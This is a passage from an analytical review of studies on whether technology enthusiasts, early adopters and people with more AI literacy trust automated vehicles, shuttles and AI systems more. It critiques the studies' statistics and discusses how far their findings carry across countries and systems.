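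Affinity was measured before the ride, so the ride can't have affected the scores. But Mosaferchi and colleagues don't say how strong the correlation was, and 19 people are too few to estimate it well. In a sample that small, only correlations above about 0.46 are statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it about one time in four, and the estimate would then be at least 50% too high.

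The paper's other results call for caution too. It reports that men trusted the car more than women did, but only two of the students were women. It also describes the correlations between trust and four of the Big Five traits as negative, then concludes that people high in those traits trust the car more.

An online survey of 628 people has the strength of longer experience, because they already drove partially automated cars, most of them at least weekly. Drivers who trusted the automation more also said they used it more (r = 0.36). The survey didn't measure affinity, but it found that more neurotic drivers trusted the automation less (path coefficient −0.18). Trust was more strongly related to how well people thought the car performed, with path coefficients of 0.38 for detecting lane markings and 0.33 for speeding up and slowing down smoothly.

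Drivers reported both their use and their trust in the same questionnaire, so the way they tend to answer questions could have raised the correlation. Frequent use may also have increased trust. The researchers recruited many participants through Tesla charging stations and owners' clubs, and excluded anyone who used the automation less than once a month. The sample therefore left out people who had tried it, distrusted it and given up, which may hide some of the differences between enthusiasts and others.

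### From trust to reliance on advice

Reliance is easier to measure in experiments with AI advice because researchers can record every decision. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people with a higher propensity to trust gave higher ratings on every part of the trust questionnaire, but they did not rely on the AI's advice significantly more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which propensity to trust also did not predict reliance. However, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) cites research in which people more inclined to trust technology relied more on correct AI advice.

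These results may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose propensity correlates with trust at 0.30, trust correlates with reliance on advice at 0.40, and propensity affects reliance only through trust. Propensity and reliance will then correlate at only 0.12, and a study needs about 540 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A null result from a smaller experiment is therefore weak evidence that the trait doesn't matter. The same arithmetic applies to affinity and early adoption.

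The 0.40 in this example is close to a real result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated readiness to rely on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. But within each of three versions of the AI's output, the correlation was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. This can happen if the versions people trusted more were also the ones they followed much more often. The version would then be a third cause, affecting both trust and behavior, and the overall correlation wouldn't show that more trusting people follow more advice.

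### How trust changes with experience

Trust in a new automated car can change within minutes. In two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University, drivers repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7 while the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. Trust rose steadily when nothing went wrong. In the first experiment, with 31 drivers, trust ratings among those who experienced no malfunction rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over seven overtaking maneuvers.

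In the first experiment, the car also asked drivers to take over when it reached the limits of what it could do. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. Among drivers who had met no malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 after a second request near the end and was 5.02 at the last measurement, hardly higher than at the start. The drive ended soon after the second request, so their trust might have recovered later.

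Some drivers also experienced a sudden malfunction, in which the car warned them, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In the second experiment, the researchers told some of the 47 drivers beforehand that reflections could confuse the sensors, and let them practice with a malfunction.

| Drivers who met a malfunction | Trust before | Straight after | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
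| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, no explanation | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust recovered within one further stretch of driving, and the prepared drivers barely lost any. Telling them about possible malfunctions didn't noticeably reduce their initial trust either. But the last two groups had 12 or fewer drivers each, so chance could explain much of the difference between them, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice. The malfunction was also harmless, and passengers might not regain trust so quickly in a real car that stopped on a motorway.

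### Whether initial differences last

Average trust scores can't show whether enthusiasts remain more trusting than wary drivers. The average rises by one point if everyone gains one point, which leaves the differences between people unchanged, but it can also rise by one point if wary drivers gain two points and enthusiasts gain none.

In all six groups across the two simulator experiments, drivers' trust scores varied less at the end of the main series of ratings than at the beginning, with standard deviations falling by 8% to 33%. Experience therefore seems to have reduced the differences between people without removing them, although part of the narrowing may have occurred because scores near 7 had little room to rise. In another simulator study by the same research group, people who felt more anxious when they were introduced to the car still trusted it less after driving with it for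 a while.

Good performance may barely raise some people's trust. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) describes three patterns among people who repeatedly worked with a robot. "Bayesian decision makers" adjust their trust in line with the evidence, "oscillators" swing widely, and "disbelievers" keep their trust low throughout. The disbelievers also had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups. The study had only 45 participants, so the groups were small, but the result suggests that low expectations can persist despite experience.

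*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) presents a decision tree that assigns people to these types before they have used the system. The tree identified 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators. Those percentages don't include the people it wrongly placed in either group, and a company would need to know how many there were before offering disbelievers special training. Decision trees can also fit the quirks of a small sample, so the tree needs testing on new people.

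To test whether affinity or early adoption still predicts trust as people gain experience, a researcher could measure both traits before a robotaxi service opens, then measure trust before the first ride and after the first, fifth and twentieth. If the correlation between affinity and trust falls from 0.30 to 0.10, experience has erased most of the initial difference between enthusiasts and wary passengers. The researcher would also need to follow people who stop riding. If wary passengers who have a bad first trip never return, while enthusiasts try again, the wary passengers who remain by the twentieth ride may trust the cars as much as the enthusiasts do, but only because the others have left.

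### Whether enthusiasts' trust is better calibrated

Enthusiasts could be better judges of a system because they explore what it can do, or worse ones because they want it to succeed. Their trust scores can't show which is true. As *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) points out, appropriate reliance depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether people's actions match the risk of the task.

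Researchers can measure appropriate reliance when they know which advice is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) looks at cases in which a person initially disagrees with the AI, and measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong.

Suppose the gadget buyer and Rosa each disagree with an AI 20 times, and the AI is right in ten cases and they are right in the other ten. He switches to the AI's answer in nine of the cases where it is right and eight where it is wrong, which gives him 11 correct answers. She switches in seven of the cases where it is right and two where it is wrong, which gives her 15. He relies on the AI more and would probably report more trust, but her reliance is better calibrated. If the AI had been right in 19 of the 20 cases, his greater willingness to switch would have given him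 more correct answers than her.

Participants in *Knowing About Knowing* also filled in the affinity scale before the task. Studies with this design can directly test whether people with high affinity are better at telling good advice from bad.

In the road study, drivers used speed control and steering together in 76% of the stretches on motorways and 63% of those on rural roads, where poor lane markings and construction sites make driving harder to automate. This difference is partial evidence that their reliance was at least roughly calibrated. A further analysis could check whether drivers with higher affinity distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of road or used the automation everywhere.

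More worryingly, in the survey of experienced drivers, those with more trust were more likely to do other things while the car drove (path coefficient 0.31), although they were supposed to keep watching the road. Only 22% said they turned the automation off when they noticed they were getting sleepy. If enthusiasts trust such a car more, they may also be more likely to misuse it.

Warning people about a system's faults doesn't necessarily improve their calibration. In *To Err Is AI!*, a training exercise showed participants that the AI and its explanations could be wrong. They then tended to rely on it less but didn't get better at estimating how well it performed. People who saw its weaknesses first were the most inclined to disregard it. In the simulator, by contrast, drivers learned about one specific fault and practiced dealing with it, which may be why their trust held up.

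### Technical understanding and AI literacy

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found some evidence that students who say they understand how chatbots work trust them less than other students do. Among 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, the 46 who said they understood how large language models work gave ChatGPT an average trust rating of 3.06 out of 5, while the 69 who said they didn't or weren't sure gave it 3.35.

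The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just significant (p = 0.049). The students also rated their own understanding, and those studying computer science, who presumably knew more, trusted ChatGPT slightly more than the rest (3.29 against 3.11, which could easily be chance). Frequency of use was more strongly linked to trust, with students who used ChatGPT more than once a week averaging 3.43 and the others 2.85. Frequent use and technical understanding went with trust in opposite directions, so a survey that combined them into one "experience" score could find no link.

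Bouyzourn and Birch also found a sign that trust was poorly calibrated. Confidence in ChatGPT's ability to give references correlated with overall trust more strongly than anything else they measured, even though ChatGPT was known for inventing references. One student they interviewed had at first trusted it for research, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. He attributed his caution to his understanding of machine learning, but checking the answers had clearly helped.

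Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it. Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more inclined to use it. Most people expect the reverse. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all chose those with higher AI literacy.

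One of the studies measured knowledge of AI separately from readiness to adopt technology. The 401 participants took a 17-question test on AI, reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and completed a ten-statement technology readiness scale. People who knew more about AI were readier to adopt technology in general (r = 0.27), and people who were readier to adopt had used AI more (0.17). Yet people who knew more had used AI less (about −0.28). When one model included both measures, along with gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy, readiness still predicted more AI use and AI knowledge still predicted less. The model therefore predicts the heaviest use among people who are eager for new technology but know little about AI.

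Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may be more amazed by it, and keener to use it, than someone who does. In a study of 1,006 Americans, people with lower AI literacy agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this partly accounted for their preference for AI over a human in tasks like writing a funny story. In another study, the link reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, and people with higher literacy were more receptive to AI. It isn't obvious whether driving seems to need human qualities. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that emphasizing this magic could lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

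Careless answers may account for part of the correlation between knowledge and use. A person who clicks at random will get about four of the 17 questions right if each has four options, and will average 3 on the five-point scale of AI use. The typical participant got about 13 right and averaged about 1.8 for use, so careless people look like uninformed heavy users. If 12 of the 401 participants had clicked at random, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18. An attention check at the start removed four people, but some of the others may have lost interest later. Repeating the analysis without people who scored no better than chance would show how much careless answers affect the correlation.

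Receptivity to AI is also different from trust. People who know less about AI may be more willing to use it but trust it less, if trust means expecting a system to be reliable. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower AI literacy were slightly more interested in AI products (the correlation between literacy and interest was about −0.07), but they also thought AI was less capable and feared its effects on humanity more.

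In another experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made a decision, discussed it with an AI and then decided again. Those with higher AI literacy were more influenced by the AI.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Outcome | People with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Self-rated AI literacy | Trust in generative AI | Trusted it more (coefficient 0.69) |
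| Bouyzourn and Birch | Self-rated understanding of language models | Trust in ChatGPT | Trusted it less (d = −0.32) |
| Tully and colleagues | Score on a 17-question test | Use in the past six months | Used it less (r = −0.28) |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | AI literacy | Reliance on the AI's view | Relied on it more (coefficient 0.18) |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure knowledge. In Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' survey about driverless cars, people's confidence in their opinions was almost unrelated to how much they knew, so self-rated literacy may mostly reflect confidence. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the first two rows are both based on self-ratings, yet their results go in opposite directions. People who say they are good with AI may be expressing enthusiasm, while people who say they understand how language models work may be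 expressing an awareness of the models' faults.

None of these results directly concerns affinity or early adoption. Rosa might score high on a test of AI knowledge, and the gadget buyer might score low. *Do Students Rely on AI?* also cites research in which people with more expertise in a task's subject were more open to technology but trusted and relied on AI less. A study of whether enthusiasts trust wisely should therefore give participants a knowledge test, an affinity scale and a measure of early adoption, then have them work with a system whose errors the researchers have recorded.

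## Applying the findings to other countries, systems and users

Suppose a bus company in Athens is about to introduce driverless shuttles and expects early adopters of technology to be the first to trust them. Its only figure comes from Kaufman and colleagues' study of American students, in which early adoption of technology correlated with trust in autonomous vehicles at about 0.31. But the company's passengers are Greek, many are over 60, and they will be riding a bus. Any of these differences could make the correlation stronger or weaker.

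### Eight countries

The link between innovativeness and willingness to use a new system can vary widely between countries, even when the system is the same. In Öztürk and colleagues' survey of 7,896 drivers, those who scored higher on innovativeness were more willing to use conditionally automated cars in all eight countries, but the correlation was 0.57 in the United States and only 0.26 in Greece. About a thousand drivers took part in each country.

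| Country | Correlation | Variance explained by age and gender | Variance added by innovativeness | Extra willingness per point of innovativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.57 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 0.56 |
| China | 0.56 | 0.2% | 31.0% | 0.43 |
| Sweden | 0.46 | 13.1% | 11.6% | 0.47 |
| United Kingdom | 0.44 | 12.0% | 10.5% | 0.44 |
| Germany | 0.38 | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.43 |
| Japan | 0.32 | 1.0% | 9.8% | 0.36 |
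| Poland | 0.32 | 2.0% | 9.7% | 0.37 |
| Greece | 0.26 | 0.1% | 7.1% | 0.34 |

The last column compares drivers of the same age and gender who are one point apart on innovativeness. Both scales run from 1 to 5.

Innovativeness correlates almost equally with willingness in the United States and China, but it adds twice as much explained variance in China. In the United States, age and gender already explain a fifth of the variance in willingness, and some of that overlaps with what innovativeness explains. In China, age and gender explain almost none of it, so there is almost no overlap.

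Innovativeness adds 31% to the explained variance in willingness in China and 7.1% in Greece, mostly because Chinese drivers' answers varied so little. Their willingness averaged 4.29 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with 1.02 in Greece. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the total was 0.24 in China and 1.04 in Greece, and innovativeness adds about 0.074 in both countries. The last column of the table better shows how much the countries differ, and its largest figure is less than twice its smallest.

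The Chinese results are also the least certain. The three willingness statements had a reliability of only 0.54 in China, against at least 0.90 everywhere else. Low reliability normally weakens a correlation, so the correlation of 0.56 between innovativeness and willingness is surprisingly high. Correcting it for unreliability in both measures gives 0.89, which would make the two almost the same thing. More likely, something else raised both scores, such as a habit of agreeing, since all seven statements are worded positively. Chinese drivers who rated their own driving skills highly were also more willing to let the car drive (r = 0.34, the highest of the eight countries), which fits that explanation.

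A link between two traits within countries doesn't explain differences between countries. Öztürk and colleagues suggest that Chinese drivers may be the most willing because they are the keenest on technology. But Japanese drivers had the lowest average innovativeness (2.94) and were still the second most willing (3.54).

Öztürk and colleagues didn't measure trust, so none of this is direct evidence about it. One of their willingness statements, that the respondent's next car will have an automated driving system if one is available, is close to a question about early adoption.

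A smaller comparison, *Preferred level of vehicle automation* (Öztürk, Wallén Warner and Özkan, 2024), also found a wide gap between Sweden and Türkiye. University students with driving licenses chose which of six levels of automation they preferred. Models combining personality, knowledge of automation and a single question about early adoption explained 18% to 21% of the variance in their preferences among 332 students in Sweden, mostly because of early adoption, but only 4% to 6% among 297 in Türkiye. The students in Sweden were up to 67 years old and those in Türkiye no older than 38, so the gap may be due as much to the samples as to the countries.

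### Twelve countries

*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 11,259 people who already used smart devices or AI applications. They rated how much they trusted AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7, and the country averages ranged from 3.01 in Ireland to 4.55 in Brazil.

People with more positive attitudes to AI trusted it more in all twelve countries, with coefficients from 0.21 to 0.41. So did people who felt that technology brought them closer to others (0.19 to 0.40). Feeling competent with technology predicted trust only in South Africa, and confidence in learning to use AI predicted it in nine countries.

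In Cvetkovic and colleagues' results, the coefficients for competence all lie between −0.02 and 0.07, so its contribution to trust is small and largely consistent across countries. This hardly supports their suggestion that competence matters for trust only in certain cultures. The largest coefficient, South Africa's 0.07, is only just significant, and if competence had no link with trust anywhere, twelve separate tests would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result.

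The count of nine countries where confidence was a significant predictor is misleading in a similar way. The coefficient was significant in the United States but not in Ireland, even though it was larger in Ireland (0.10, compared with 0.07). The analysis included 1,269 people in the United States and 340 in Ireland, so a smaller coefficient could reach significance in the United States.

The finding about attitudes is consistent but may be partly circular. One attitude statement is "Much of society will benefit from a future full of Artificial Intelligence", and people who distrust AI are unlikely to agree with it, whatever their country. Agreement also reflects a belief about AI rather than a general trait such as affinity for technology or early adoption, neither of which Cvetkovic and colleagues measured.

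### From cars to buses

The closest evidence for the Athens company comes from Germany. In *Predicting acceptance of autonomous shuttle buses by personality profiles*, Schandl, Fischer and Hudecek (2023) showed a video of a driverless shuttle ride to 388 people, most of them young women, and asked whether they planned to use such a shuttle. Interest in new technology correlated with that intention at 0.25. Innovativeness correlated with willingness at 0.38 among German drivers judging automated cars.

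The bus may account for some of this difference. Passengers don't have to buy the bus or learn to operate it, so being keen on gadgets should matter less. But Schandl and colleagues also used a different questionnaire and a much younger sample, and measured intention with a single question.

Trust in new technologies in general predicted intention better than interest in technology did, with a coefficient of 0.36 compared with 0.25. The two measures correlated at 0.40. In a model with both, the coefficient for interest would fall to about 0.13, and interest would add only about 1% to the explained variance. If the Athens company has room for only one of these measures, it should ask about trust in new technologies.

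### Chatbots, robots, surgery and weapons

A person's disposition probably predicts trust more strongly when people can't easily try the system. Anyone can try a chatbot for free and check some of its answers within minutes. The people in Scholz and colleagues' study had seen only short videos of the robots they rated, so they had little other information to base their ratings on. A patient can't try out an autonomous surgeon before an operation, and very few citizens will ever operate an autonomous weapon.

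In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues compared support for several of these technologies among the same 1,000 Americans. They scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, combining self-reported use with two test questions. Each extra point was associated with about 0.09 points more support for autonomous vehicles on a four-point scale. They call this a 9% increase, but they seem to have read the coefficient as a percentage. At that rate, support would be nearly half a point higher at the top of the familiarity scale than at the bottom, though only three people reached the top.

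Familiarity with AI went with more support for every use except weapons. That exception depends on how familiarity is measured, because people who used AI at home or at work were also more supportive of weapons. Answers to the test questions alone didn't predict support for any of the four technologies. Horowitz and colleagues think the questions may have been too hard, but the result also fits the evidence that using AI and understanding it can relate to trust in different ways.

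The researchers expected people who already let others drive them to be more willing to let a machine do it. Among people who had never used ride-hailing apps, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, familiarity with AI and other characteristics. But people who use these apps may simply be quicker to adopt new services, a tendency the study didn't measure. People without a driving license provide a better test, because they depend on other drivers whether or not they like new technology. They were only slightly more supportive than license holders (2.52 versus 2.37), and the difference was not significant.

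The evidence for contempt is weaker than the evidence for trust in Horowitz and colleagues' paper, subtitled *How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt*. They argue that people resist automation of tasks they are used to doing themselves, citing the fact that people supported autonomous vehicles more than they were willing to ride in one (2.41 against 2.19 in 2020). But the same gap appeared for surgery, which almost nobody in the survey can have performed, so fear of personal harm is a simpler explanation for both. A finding about public support for a technology is therefore a poor guide to who would trust it with their own safety.

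### Four types of early ChatGPT user

Trust can vary widely even among early adopters of the same system. For *Who uses general-purpose AI?* (2026), Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann surveyed 344 people who used ChatGPT at least once a month. They ran the survey in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and grouped respondents by their answers on six topics, including usefulness, trust and privacy.

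| Type | Share of users | Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 7) | Privacy concerns (1 to 7) | Used it more than once a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Enthusiasts | 25.6% | 5.28 | 4.51 | 72% |
| Naïve Pragmatists | 20.6% | 4.40 | 2.21 | 59% |
| Cautious Adopters | 35.5% | 4.26 | 4.78 | 43% |
| Reserved Explorers | 18.3% | 3.28 | 4.33 | 33% |

Trust averaged about 4.4 across all four types, slightly above neutral. Many people evidently started using ChatGPT early without trusting it much. The Pragmatists rated it highly useful and used it often, but their trust was close to neutral.

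The types differ in trust partly because Gerling and colleagues used trust to create them. The differences in general propensity to trust technology are more informative, since the researchers did not use that measure to form the types. It averaged 5.6 among Enthusiasts and 4.6 among Reserved Explorers. One statistical criterion favored nine types, but the researchers settled on four because nine would be impractical for companies to use.

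The study also has an unusual measure of "trust", which mostly covers whether people think ChatGPT is honest, fair and well-intentioned. Statements about its competence grouped with those about satisfaction, so they count towards usefulness instead. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is very capable but has no intentions could therefore get a low trust score.

These users were also not necessarily early adopters compared with their peers. Gerling and colleagues recruited them from 1,000 people on that website who said they could program, and 56.5% of those people already used ChatGPT at least monthly.

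### When use rises and trust falls

Among software developers, use of AI tools has risen while trust in them has fallen. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, but the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. The share with a favorable opinion of the tools fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, as Tech.co's *Survey* reports.

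The figures suggest that skepticism among the newest users can't fully explain the drop in average trust, although it could lower the average without anyone changing their mind. If the trust question covers everyone who uses or plans to use the tools, that group was 76 in every 100 developers in 2024, and the 43% who trusted the tools were about 33 people. If all of them kept their trust and none of the eight newcomers had any, 33 out of 84, or 39%, would still trust the tools. The reported figure was 33%, so some of the earlier users must have lost trust, or different kinds of people must have answered the survey.

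The second possibility is real, because respondents choose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers in general. It adds that in 2025 Stack Overflow changed its question from whether developers use AI tools to how often they use them, which could have affected the reported rise. The survey ended on June 23, 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), and coding tools have improved greatly since then.

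Trust that has fallen may now be better calibrated, so the decline isn't necessarily a bad sign. Developers who run AI-generated code soon find out whether it works, and those who expected too much will become more cautious while still finding the tool worth using.

Trends among the general public are harder to establish. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 40% of Britons had used a large language model and a 2026 survey in which 58% had. Different organizations ran the two surveys, so differences in their questions or samples may explain some of the increase.

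Enock and Margetts' own survey of 2,002 people in December 2025 shows how much results can depend on the sample. Its respondents matched the UK population in age, gender and region, yet 93% had used a language model. About 68% used one at least weekly, compared with 35% in the 2026 survey. Enock and Margetts recruited from an online panel, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

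Between 63% and 70% of these respondents trusted the models' information at least somewhat on topics such as health and elections. Since most people in the sample were regular users, trust in the wider population may be lower. 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both. A researcher who asks only about enthusiasm could therefore mistake worried people for trusting ones.

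### Why early adoption may predict less as use spreads

When few people use a system, you can infer a lot about someone from the fact that they use it. Suppose that readiness to adopt follows a bell curve and that the most ready people always start using a system first. The table gives the average readiness of users and non-users, in standard deviations from the population average.

| Share of people who use the system | Users | Non-users |
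|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.06 | −0.11 |
| 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 93% | +0.14 | −1.92 |

The top row resembles driverless taxis in Los Angeles, where a study of users mostly samples enthusiasts. The bottom row resembles chatbots in Enock and Margetts' sample. Once 93% of people use a system, its users are close to average, and the few people who still don't use it are unusual.

A questionnaire about readiness to adopt avoids this problem, but its correlation with trust may still fall once people have used the system, because their trust then also depends on how well it has worked for them. Suppose the correlation is 0.40 before launch, and good and bad experiences unrelated to readiness then double the variance of trust. The correlation drops to 0.40 / √2, or about 0.28, even if readiness makes the same difference to trust as before.

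This is only a prediction, because none of these surveys measured early adoption and trust in the same population while use spread. The link between the two could persist if a system keeps changing. Someone who has used a chatbot for three years may never have let it book and pay for a trip, and the first people to try that may again be the enthusiasts.

### Checks before borrowing a result

The Athens company can now check how far the American correlation of 0.31 applies to its shuttles.

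The company should first compare the outcomes. The American figure measures trust, the Greek one willingness to use a car, and the German one plans to ride a bus. The company should also compare who or what people are trusting. In Ireland, positive attitudes to AI predicted trust in AI (0.23) but not in the companies that develop it (0.06). A study of trust in vehicles may therefore not help the company predict whether passengers will trust its operators.

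A company applying a study's findings to its own system should check that the two systems are similar in ways that affect trust, such as who could get hurt and whether anyone on board can intervene. A shuttle with an attendant is closer to an ordinary bus than to a driverless taxi. The company should also check how many people had used the studied system at the time of the study. Kaufman and colleagues' survey predates most of the growth in robotaxis, but it may suit a city where driverless vehicles are still new.

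Comparing results across languages requires evidence that the questions work the same way in each, a property called measurement invariance. To compare correlations, each statement should reflect the trait about equally strongly in both languages. To compare averages, people with the same level of the trait must also give the same answers on average. If a Greek translation made "I am among the first to acquire new technology" sound boastful, fewer people would agree with it. Greek respondents would then appear less innovative than they are, even if the correlation with trust stayed the same.

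Careful translation helps but doesn't guarantee invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in every country. Cvetkovic and colleagues had native speakers translate their questions, then had the translations put back into English as a check. Öztürk and colleagues cite evidence of invariance for their questions about traffic, but not for those about innovativeness or willingness, so some of the differences between their eight countries could come from the wording.

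Using the wrong correlation could lead the company to misjudge passengers' willingness. Suppose it invites the most innovative tenth of its passengers to a trial. They would be about 1.75 standard deviations above average in innovativeness. With the American correlation from the eight-country survey (0.57), the company would expect their willingness to be one standard deviation above average. With the Greek correlation (0.26), it would expect their willingness to be less than half a standard deviation above average.

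A local pilot study would be safer. If the company asked 200 passengers about early adoption and trust in the shuttle and found a correlation of 0.30, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.42. That interval is still wide, but it would come from the company's own passengers judging its own shuttle.
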